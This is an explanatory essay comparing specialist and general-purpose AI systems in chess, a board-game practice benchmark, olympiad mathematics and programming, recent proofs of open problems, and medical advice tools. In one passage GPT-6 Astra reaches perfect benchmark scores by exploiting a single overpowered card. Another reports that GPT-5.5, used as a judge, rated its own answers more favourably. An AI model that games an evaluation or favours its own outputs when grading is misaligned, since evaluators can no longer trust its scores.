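Most chess engines search through possible moves and use an evaluator to score the positions they reach. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* describes a simple engine that three students wrote in 2001 and that beat their professor. The engine listed every possible sequence of four moves and scored each final position by counting pieces, with nine points for a queen and five for a rook. It then worked backwards, assuming White would always choose the move leading to the highest score and Black the move leading to the lowest.

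A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means scoring about 1.5 million (35⁴) positions. Alpha-beta search skips most of them. Suppose an engine has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that a different move would let the opponent win its queen. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. In the best case, this cuts the 1.5 million positions to about 2,450, and the engine still chooses the same move.

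Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined alpha-beta search with a handwritten evaluator. Stockfish, the leading engine today, still uses alpha-beta search but has a neural network as its evaluator. Its developers added the network in 2020 and had removed the last handwritten rules by version 16.1, according to that version's release notes. In the Computer Chess Index (2026), version 12, the first with the network, is rated 168 points higher than version 11 in fast games.

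AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who will win and gives each legal move a probability of being best. The search then repeatedly examines whichever move has the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has already tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1. A move with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.6 that the search has tried 80 times scores 0.57. A move with Q = 0.4 and P = 0.2 that it has tried three times scores 0.86, so the search looks at the neglected move next. After each game, training adjusts the network to predict the result and the moves that the search preferred, which gives the next search better guesses to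 start from. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, credit AlphaZero with showing that a network trained in this way could surpass the best engines with handwritten evaluators.

AlphaZero's method also mastered Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but each game needed its own network and training. A network of this kind trained to play Go on the standard 19 × 19 board cannot easily play even on a 13 × 13 board. AlphaZero's success therefore shows that one general learning method can produce specialists in several tasks, but not that one trained system can be good at all of them.

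### How well general-purpose models play

The Computer Chess Index rates Stockfish 18 at between 3553 and 3665, depending on how much time the engines have, and Stockfish 19 is up to 44 points stronger. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882. He was still the world number one in November 2026, but Lichess' *Total Chess Pilot 2026* (2026) reported that his rating had fallen to a 15-year low. Engines get their ratings mainly by playing one another, so comparisons with people are rough. Taken at face value, the ratings imply that Carlsen at his peak would score about one point in 90 games against Stockfish 18.

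Language models were very weak at chess until recently. In August 2025 the Kaggle Game Arena held a tournament for eight leading models. They received the game as text, with no tools and nothing to check that their moves were legal. OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, according to Chessdom. But *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* reproduces a post in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the models overall played "not very well atm".

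*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) used an even easier test. Each model played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random, and could ask for the board and a list of legal moves at any time. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, won 45 per cent of their games on average. Other models won less than 1 per cent, and lost 72 per cent by failing to follow the instructions. Against a chess engine at low settings, o3 earned a rating of 758, slightly above the average for players on Chess.com.

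Models improved quickly in 2026. The table compares ratings from two sources. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against engines of various strengths, and ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* is an independent leaderboard. Both use scales based on the chess website Lichess, where ratings run higher than the international federation's.

| Player | October 2026 study | Leaderboard, mid-November 2026 | Moves legal at first attempt |
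|---|---|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | – | 2243 (13 games) | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2201 | 2178 (18 games) | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 1996 (61 games) | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | – | 1867 (11 games) | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2071 | 1587 (23 games) | 98.7% |

The leaderboard rates Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2130 on the international federation's scale, which would make it an expert but not a master. Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about one point in 22 games against the median grandmaster. The leaderboard has no result for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released that month.

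These ratings are uncertain. By the formula that Kolasani and colleagues use, 32 games give a margin of error of at least 120 points either way, and the leaderboard's range for Gemini 4 Carbon is 2038 to 2449. Test conditions also matter. GPT-5.6 Sol's two ratings are 484 points apart, which is probably not due to chance. A difference between the scales doesn't explain the gap well either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's two ratings nearly agree. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated only 1511 on the LLM CHESS leaderboard in April 2026, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

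Puzzles avoid some of these problems because every model faces the same positions. The research group Epoch AI generated 100 new ones, each with a single best move, from games that began with six random moves by each side. Its *Chess Puzzles* (2025) reports that the best model in December 2025 solved fewer than 40 per cent. Five human players tried 20 puzzles each. Two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75 per cent, and the other three solved between 40 and 50 per cent. All the models in the table are newer than the December 2025 result.

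### Why general models fall behind

A language model has no built-in search, but it can work through possible moves in writing, which improves its play. On the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 is rated 645 without reasoning and 1072 with a lot of it. GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 1225 at low effort to 1587 at high effort, though its rating drops slightly at the highest setting.

Still, the lack of search cannot be the main reason for the gap. The network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, is stronger than most grandmasters even without searching. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives its rating in the study by Bhaskar and colleagues as 2987. The network has only 240 million parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of the number in a leading language model, but it was trained entirely on chess.

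Training probably also explains some odd results among the language models. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in 2023, is rated 1643 on the leaderboard. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is rated only 501 at its highest reasoning setting, although it is far more capable at most other things. The older model may have seen more records of chess games in training, or later training may have made the newer one worse at using them. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how well it plays chess.

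Older models also had trouble keeping track of the board. GPT-4 made a legal move at the first attempt 87 per cent of the time. At that rate, only about one game in 280 would reach move 40 without an illegal attempt, and the leaderboard rates GPT-4 below a program that moves at random. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 99.5 per cent, about four games in five would reach move 40 without an illegal attempt. Illegal moves are therefore no longer the main problem for the best models, though a model that has lost track of a piece can also make a terrible legal move.

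### Training a language model on chess

Bhaskar and colleagues tried to close the gap by connecting a small general-purpose language model to Leela's network. Their system, Queen, has about 4 billion parameters. They first trained the connection on questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check or what would be attacked after a series of moves. They then gave it several thousand of GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations of positions.

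At that point Queen had a rating of 1782. Seven further rounds of training raised it to 2697, nearly the level of the median grandmaster. In each round, Queen analysed a position and the positions after its three most promising moves. Another language model combined these analyses into a better explanation of the original position, and Queen learned to produce that explanation directly. Stockfish filtered out bad moves.

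Queen's modest lead over general models on individual positions compounds over a game. In 1,000 positions from human games, Queen avoided a serious mistake 97 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If errors were independent, Queen would get through 40 moves without a serious mistake about 31 per cent of the time, and Gemini about 1 per cent.

Most of this skill seems to depend on Leela, the specialist inside Queen. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela's network with a written list of where each piece stood, the system lost all 32 games. They report a rating of 514 for this version, but a player that loses every game could be any amount weaker than its opponents. The comparison also came before the seven rounds of extra training, so it does not show how far a language model could get without Leela. Queen does more than copy Leela, since it chose a different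 move in 54 per cent of positions that had at least five good moves.

Other attempts to train small language models on chess have been less successful. One such model, C1-4B, also lost all 32 of its games in the same study. *ChessArena* (2025) tested a chess-trained version of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3. When the model received a list of legal moves, 0.2 per cent of its moves were illegal, compared with 31 per cent without the list. None of these experiments trained a model as large as GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so the gap might be much easier to close at that scale.

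It is also unclear how chess training affects a model's other skills. Bhaskar and colleagues left the language model unchanged while they trained the connection, but they adjusted the language model in later rounds and tested Queen only on chess. They had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the explanations out of 5. Queen scored 4.45 for fluency, while all the other models scored at least 4.94. For use of chess concepts, Queen scored 2.76 and Sol scored 3.61. Queen's lower scores could be a sign that chess training damaged the language model, but the original model was small and may never have written as well as the others.

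### Learning a game by playing it

Chess masters and AlphaZero became good through practice. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use, so it can carry lessons from one game to the next only in its notes and summaries of what it has done. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether these are enough for a model to get better with practice. Models repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure, mostly card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can achieve up to 21 objectives. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

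Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs and remained far below the 20 objectives an expert achieved. The models were bad at avoiding fatigue, which removes cards from a player's deck and ends the day when none are left. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round to fatigue, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few different decks, even though the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

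Within three months, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that summarises that researcher's reports. The best human player in Epoch's experiments had used the same trick. Epoch then banned the card to measure learning more broadly.

A model could score well because it was good at the game from the start, so Epoch measures learning separately. It compares a model's best score in two games after eight practice games with its best score in two games without practice. When outside auditors reviewed the test in July, practice gave no measurable benefit or made scores worse. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained between two and three.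 The auditors thought the set-up held models back, so these gains may understate what models can learn. Even so, the gains are small compared with AlphaZero's progress from random moves to superhuman chess.

### Does a borrowed engine count?

A defender of generalists can reply that a language model does not need to be good at chess, because it can run Stockfish and copy its moves. It could also write an engine, as the three students did. Coding agents can now build a system like AlphaZero, according to the forum post *Frontier coding agents can now implement an AlphaZero*.

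Whether such help should count depends on the purpose of the test. A test of what AI can do in practice should give a model every tool it would have at work. But researchers who want to know whether different abilities go together should not let it use Stockfish, because every model that could copy moves would then play about equally well, and scores that do not vary cannot correlate with anything. The skill would also belong to Stockfish, since a complete beginner could win by copying its moves.

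Writing a chess engine deserves more credit because the model has to understand search, design an evaluator and correct its own errors, all of which are part of its ability to program. If it could write a strong engine for any new game, it would have a general ability to produce winning play, even if it still played chess poorly unaided.

Some aids only help a model use what it has already worked out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of unfamiliar games when the software around it carried forward the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved the model's earlier reasoning. Neither setup supplied any knowledge of the games, so it is fair to count the higher score as the model's own.

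The reply works best for tasks that resemble chess, with exact rules and an easy way to try out millions of moves. Understanding AI argues that most important tasks depend instead on knowledge that extra computing power cannot replace. One commenter objects that chess engines need knowledge too, since no rule of chess makes a rook worth five points. But AlphaZero could learn such things by playing itself, and nobody can run an organisation a million times to see which decisions work. Even in Earthborne Rangers, which Epoch had turned into a computer game, letting the July models write and run code brought no significant improvement.

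## Purpose-built and general systems in olympiad mathematics and programming

In contest mathematics and programming, as in chess, a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Purpose-built systems led in mathematics in 2024, and extra training for contests gave models a large advantage in programming. Within about a year, general reasoning models had overtaken the specialists in both fields, which has not happened in chess.

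### Two specialists at the mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's problems, one point short of a gold medal. Of the 609 contestants that year, 58 won gold.

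AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People have written few proofs in Lean, so Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, its general language model, to translate about a million problems into it. AlphaProof then learned by AlphaZero's method. It searched over possible proof steps and trained on each proof that passed the check, which helped it solve harder problems. It trained this way for weeks before the contest and also during it, practising on its own variations of each contest problem until it found a full solution.

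AlphaGeometry 2 solves only geometry problems. It combines a language model, trained on artificially generated examples, with a program that applies rules of logic. It solved the contest's geometry problem in 19 seconds by adding one point to the diagram, which created the similar triangles that the proof needed.

The two systems had some advantages over the students. People translated the problems into formal language for the systems by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including one that only five students solved. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging.

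### General models reach gold

In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached the gold-medal standard with a general reasoning model. Both models scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, by solving five problems and failing the sixth, which was again in combinatorics. The improvement on AlphaProof's result was small relative to the threshold, but the conditions were much closer to the students', because the models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the official time limits.

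*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google as saying that it trained its olympiad version of Gemini on more problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and gave it good solutions to earlier problems and general tips for the contest. The post describes this preparation as mostly general and far less specialised than what human contestants get. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* quotes OpenAI's team as saying that it "really prioritized general purpose techniques". Three researchers did the final work in two months, using infrastructure OpenAI had already built for its other models.

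Being general was not enough to win a gold medal. Grok 4, a general model from xAI, scored 11.9 per cent on the same problems, or about 5 points out of 42. The two gold-medal models were experimental versions with better training in long reasoning.

### Hand-designed strategies in programming

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialist and a general model in more detail, this time in programming. It starts from o1, a general model trained by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful attempts) to reason at length before answering. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO, OpenAI trained o1 further on hard programming problems and called the result o1-ioi.

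OpenAI's researchers also designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit. Contestants earn points for solving parts of a problem, so the procedure treated each part as a separate task. For each part, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs and 256 test inputs. The procedure grouped programs that gave identical outputs, then scored each group by the quality of its programs and how well they did on the tests. A group's score fell each time the procedure submitted one of its programs, so a single wrong idea was less likely to use up all 50 submissions allowed per problem.

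OpenAI measured how much each addition helped by simulating contests on the website Codeforces, which rates programmers on a scale like chess's Elo system:

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general model without reasoning training | 808 | 11 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, after extra training in programming | 1807 | 93 |
| The same, rejecting programs that failed the published tests | 2092 | 96 |
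| The same, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 (early version), without the procedure | 2724 | 99.8 |

Specialising o1 to make o1-ioi raised its rating by 541 points, 407 of which came from choosing answers better. But o3, OpenAI's next general reasoning model, was rated 510 points higher than o1-ioi. If the Elo formula for chess applies, o3 would finish ahead of o1-ioi about 95 per cent of the time.

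At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi competed live under the students' rules, with ten hours for six problems. It scored 213 points out of 600, in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have earned an average of 156 points, and submitting all 10,000 would have earned 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. Its method of choosing which programs to submit therefore gained only 57 of the 206 points that perfect selection could have added to the random score.

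OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems, with the same limit of 50 submissions. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 for which o3 had used the most computation. With this simple selection rule, o3 scored 396 points. o1-ioi would have scored 33 points fewer even with perfect selection, so o3 must also have been better at writing the programs.

During training, o3 learned to do some of the checking that OpenAI's researchers had designed by hand for o1-ioi. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a slow but simple one that tried every possibility, and compared the two programs' answers on small cases.

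The general progress from o1 to o3 raised the Codeforces rating by nearly twice as much as everything OpenAI had done to specialise o1. This doesn't prove that specialising had stopped helping. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and the paper doesn't report results for o3 with o1-ioi's extra training or selection procedure.

General models soon did better. At the 2025 IOI, a group of OpenAI's reasoning models, none of them trained specially for the contest, scored high enough for sixth place among 330 human contestants, though OpenAI used extra software to help choose which answers to submit. At that year's world finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, a version of Gemini solved 10, and the best human team solved 11.

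### How general were the models behind the 2026 proofs?

In 2026 OpenAI's models moved from contest problems to problems that no mathematician had solved. These results are better evidence of ability because there was no answer to memorise, but OpenAI has disclosed less about some of the models than it did about o3.

| Result in 2026 | Model | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of a conjecture in discrete geometry (May) | Unreleased general-purpose model | Unclear |
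| Cycle double cover conjecture | GPT-5.6 Sol, released to the public | Up to 64 |
| Ten results in several fields (August) | Early version of GPT-6 Astra, since released | Unclear |
| Navier–Stokes problem (September) | Internal model, special training unclear | About 10,000 |
| Unique Games Conjecture (October) | The same internal model | Unclear, but one for most results released that day |
| Local smoothing conjecture (October) | Unclear | Unclear |

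OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* attributes the May result to a "general-purpose reasoning model", not one trained specifically for mathematics. The central idea came from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics far from discrete geometry. The next proof came from an ordinary commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI used to settle a question about networks that had been open for more than half a century, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The prompt told the model not to give up.

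The August results also came from a model intended for general use. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes results on sphere packing, error-correcting codes, group theory and quantum games. Finding all ten would have cost roughly $2,000 at the public price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

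The Navier–Stokes effort was far larger. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents working at once found the proof in 88 hours. Work on the problem used about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), and OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

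OpenAI's researchers guided the agents but did not supply the proof. They told some groups to look for a proof that fluids always stay smooth and others to look for a counterexample. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used software to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. Because the result came from a large group of agents and people working together, it is weaker evidence of what one copy of the model could do alone.

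Most of the October proofs needed no such organisation and came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) attributes the proofs to the same internal model and reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by the most expensive version of ChatGPT. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), and OpenAI published 372 results, or roughly one for every eleven attempts.

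One of these was the Unique Games Conjecture, which states roughly that for problems with many constraints to satisfy at once, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026). Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Moshkovitz found the paper horribly written, but said the proof introduced "a completely new bizarre code". The model had therefore done more than apply a standard method that human specialists had overlooked.

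The third famous proof concerned local smoothing, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus over time. A model found the proof on 18 October and had it formalized in Lean the next day, according to 凤凰网's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), a Chinese news report. The proof also settles, in all dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof as a model's discovery, but it is unclear whether that model had special mathematical training or worked in a team.

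OpenAI's accounts of the Navier–Stokes proof and the 6 October release neither call the internal model general-purpose nor mention special training in mathematics, but they give some reasons to think it was general. OpenAI says it performed exceptionally well on benchmarks "including mathematics", which implies it could do other things. OpenAI is also working towards releasing the model. Its agents could read web pages, run code and exchange messages, none of which AlphaProof was built to do.

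The wide range of results is further evidence of generality, at least within mathematics. By 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of the subject, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). General models now also do the kind of formal proof work that AlphaProof specialised in. GPT-6 Astra, a publicly available model, took 17 hours to translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verify it.

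### Why the order reversed

Money is part of the explanation, because a company can spend far more on a model that it sells for hundreds of purposes than on one that enters a single contest. In the toy model of practice, a generalist overtakes a specialist once the generalist's budget is large enough and enough of its practice carries over. OpenAI's three olympiad researchers needed only two months for their final push because the company had already paid for most of what they used.

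Specialist systems also depended on general models from the start. AlphaProof contained a language model with prior general training and learned from problems that Gemini had translated. The first version of o1-ioi was simply o1. Any improvement in the general model could improve the specialist too, but adapting each new version took time and effort. Google DeepMind also tested, on the 2024 olympiad problems, a Gemini-based system that worked in ordinary language. A year later, the company won gold with a general model.

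The training method also mattered. A model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once if it makes 1,000 attempts. If a computer can check the answers, it will find any successful attempt, and training can then make similar attempts more likely. Without a reliable check, the developer can't tell which attempt was correct. The same method works for any subject with checkable answers, so a developer doesn't need to invent a new one for each contest.

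Checkable answers don't fully explain why general models do well in mathematics and programming, because chess results are also easy to check and general models still lose badly to chess engines. Developers have probably put much less effort into training general models on chess than on mathematics and code, which are worth more to their customers. Fast search also helps more in chess, where each position has few legal moves and an engine can examine millions of positions. A mathematician has far more possible next steps and needs broad knowledge to guess which are worth trying.

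### Is a general model a bundle of specialists?

If developers train models heavily on mathematics and code, a sceptic can argue that the models are not general. Each model may have separate skills in mathematics, programming and, to a mediocre standard, chess, with no common ability underlying them. In that case, newer specialists won the contests, and their wins are no evidence for general ability.

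In 2024 Google DeepMind used one system for olympiad geometry and another for the rest of olympiad mathematics. Later models do both, and many other tasks, in a single system. This doesn't prove that general ability is one quantity, because a single network could store many skills without any of them improving the others.

The models' uneven abilities support the objection. o3 reached the 99.8th percentile on Codeforces but was only a little better than average at chess. A person who reasoned that well about programs would probably learn to play better chess with a little practice. Benchmark scores also reflect developers' different emphases, as one would expect if models were good mainly at what they were trained for.

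Within mathematics, however, the objection is weak. To disprove the geometry conjecture, the model had to identify number theory as relevant and combine the two subjects in one argument. Separate specialists in geometry and number theory would not have been enough unless something connected them. A bundle of specialists that covered most areas of mathematics and could invent new constructions in them could reasonably be called a general mathematician.

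It is harder to tell how far the ability extends beyond mathematics and code. OpenAI's paper reports that o3, without any special strategy for choosing answers, scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. OpenAI takes this as a sign that better reasoning helps outside contests. But repairing software is still programming, and o3's training may have included similar repairs.

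The sceptic could be right even though newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, because a company that doubles its training budget can improve every skill in a bundle at once without any of them helping the others. The two views can be told apart by testing subjects that the extra training left out. A model trained harder on mathematics should also improve at, say, planning a journey or analysing a contract if skills carry over, but not if the model is a bundle.

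A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on mathematics and code and another copy for just as long on ordinary text, then testing both in unrelated subjects. Comparing o1 with o3 cannot replace this experiment, because o3 differed in the amount of its training and possibly also in the subjects it covered. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games suggests that some reasoning skills carry over, but the evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed how much the model had practised on similar games.

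## Medical AI tools and general-purpose models

General models overtook specialised systems in mathematics and programming contests, where a computer can often check the answer. Medical advice is harder to score because good doctors may recommend different things for the same patient. Two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether doctors get better answers from specialised tools or general models.

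The specialised tools are also built on language models. A typical one searches a library of medical papers and guidelines for passages relevant to the doctor's question, and a language model then writes an answer based on them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Such a tool is much less specialised than a chess engine. It probably shares most of its abilities with the general models it competes against, and any advantage has to come from the library, instructions or extra training its makers added.

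### Opposite results in the same month

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, tested two widely used tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, compared them with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Five hundred of the questions came from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Another 500 came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that consists mostly of conversations with patients. A language model normally grades each HealthBench reply against a list of points that a good reply should cover. The last 100 were real questions from doctors. Twelve clinicians judged the answers to these without knowing which system had written them, and made 1,800 ratings in all.

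The general models did better than the tools on the benchmarks and on several qualities the clinicians rated. Both companies objected. OpenEvidence alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws" and asked the journal to retract the paper, according to JMIR. It also argued that the general models had probably seen the benchmark questions during training, as Kucharski describes in *Benchmark bickering*. That is plausible for MedQA, which has been public for years. But earlier exposure can't explain the clinicians' ratings, because the 100 real questions were not public.

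A better objection is that OpenEvidence is a product for doctors, so a benchmark made mostly of conversations with patients partly tests it on something it wasn't designed to do. The timing may also have been unfair, because the researchers seem to have updated only the general models. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, used older general models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), but the tools' MedQA scores are the same in both versions. Still, the older general models were already ahead of the tools.

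Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, and 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, again without knowing which system had written which. The main measure was

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

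For accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of +25 percentage points, compared with about −2 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and −21 for GPT-5.5. Doctors often rated the answers about equally accurate. In comparisons between OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, they did so 40 per cent of the time, while they rated OpenEvidence more accurate 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 more accurate 15 per cent of the time. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources.

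Doctors tended to prefer longer answers, which probably put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage because its answer was the shorter one in 83 per cent of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence had a win difference of +17 for accuracy even when its answer was the shorter one.

This study has a conflict of interest of its own. None of its authors works for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors who took part. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and the 1 in 80 or so who finished the survey may not be typical. About half of them already had OpenEvidence accounts. Familiarity with its style seems to have helped OpenEvidence a little, since its win difference for accuracy was 34 points among account holders and 23 among the rest.

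In each study, the system that did well was the one whose users had supplied the real questions. Feng and colleagues point out that the 100 questions in the *Nature Medicine* paper came from an organisation's private version of ChatGPT. Doctors may take different problems to ChatGPT and to OpenEvidence, and each set of questions may suit the product it came from.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also tried 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, with a win difference of 14 points. General models therefore lost on HealthBench in this study but won on it in the other, probably in large part because the grading differed. Doctors comparing two answers can reward things that are missing from a grading list and, when busy, skip points that are on it. Automatic grading can also favor the grader's own answers. When Feng and colleagues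 asked GPT-5.5 to judge the same pairs, it rated its own answers much more favorably than the doctors had.

### Harm in real consultations

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the NOHARM benchmark from 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice. It uses no questions from either company's users. Panels of doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. A system loses marks both for recommending harmful actions and for leaving out important ones.

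In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer, which Wu and colleagues present as the weaker one, was to give the next dose more slowly and with extra medication.

The first version of the benchmark gave each system three marks: safety (avoiding harm), completeness (including every important action) and restraint (leaving out actions of doubtful value). It combined them with a harmonic mean:

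overall = 3 / (1/safety + 1/completeness + 1/restraint)

This punishes a weakness in any one of them. Marks of 70, 70 and 40 give 56, compared with an ordinary average of 60.

ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* ranks LiSA 1.0, a specialised tool from the medical publisher AMBOSS, first with 62.3 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.9, Glass Health, another specialised tool, 59.0, and GPT-5 58.3. LiSA's narrow lead came from completeness, on which it scored highest of all 31 systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on safety. LiSA was statistically indistinguishable from four general models in the share of cases with at least one severe error.

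Completeness matters because 77 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. A system that always told the patient not to worry would have caused severe harm in about 29 of the 100 cases. The best system caused severe harm in about 9 and the worst in 22.

The specialised tools did better still when Wu and colleagues revised the benchmark in 2026. Four of them outperformed a group of the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the best freely downloadable model. The tools also handled changes to the wording or details of a case better. However, the general models performed their best only when the prompt asked for a complete answer, which the tools did not need. Some of the tools' advantage in everyday use may therefore come from good instructions, which a hospital could give to a general model for free.

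Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the result. Wu and colleagues published 30 per cent of the cases and kept the rest private. To see how leaked questions would affect scores, they trained a small model on the published cases. It scored nearly perfectly on those and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the systems being evaluated showed that pattern.

NOHARM is the best evidence so far that a specialised tool can beat the leading general models at giving medical advice. But it covers only written consultations about outpatients, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since.

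Safety was also related to general ability. In the first version, it correlated at 0.61 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, so those scores accounted for about 37 per cent of the variance in safety. Completeness did not correlate significantly with any outside benchmark.

### Does medical training improve the same model?

OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what medical training adds. A cleaner experiment is to train a copy of a general model further on medical material and test it against the original.

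In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to the general-purpose models they were adapted from. The extra training was mostly on medical papers, guidelines and exam questions. On questions about doctors' notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical version was significantly better than the original in 27 per cent of comparisons and significantly worse in 57 per cent. When the researchers then trained both versions on practice questions for each test, the medical versions scored 1.6 percentage points higher on average in tests of medical knowledge, but no better on doctors' notes.

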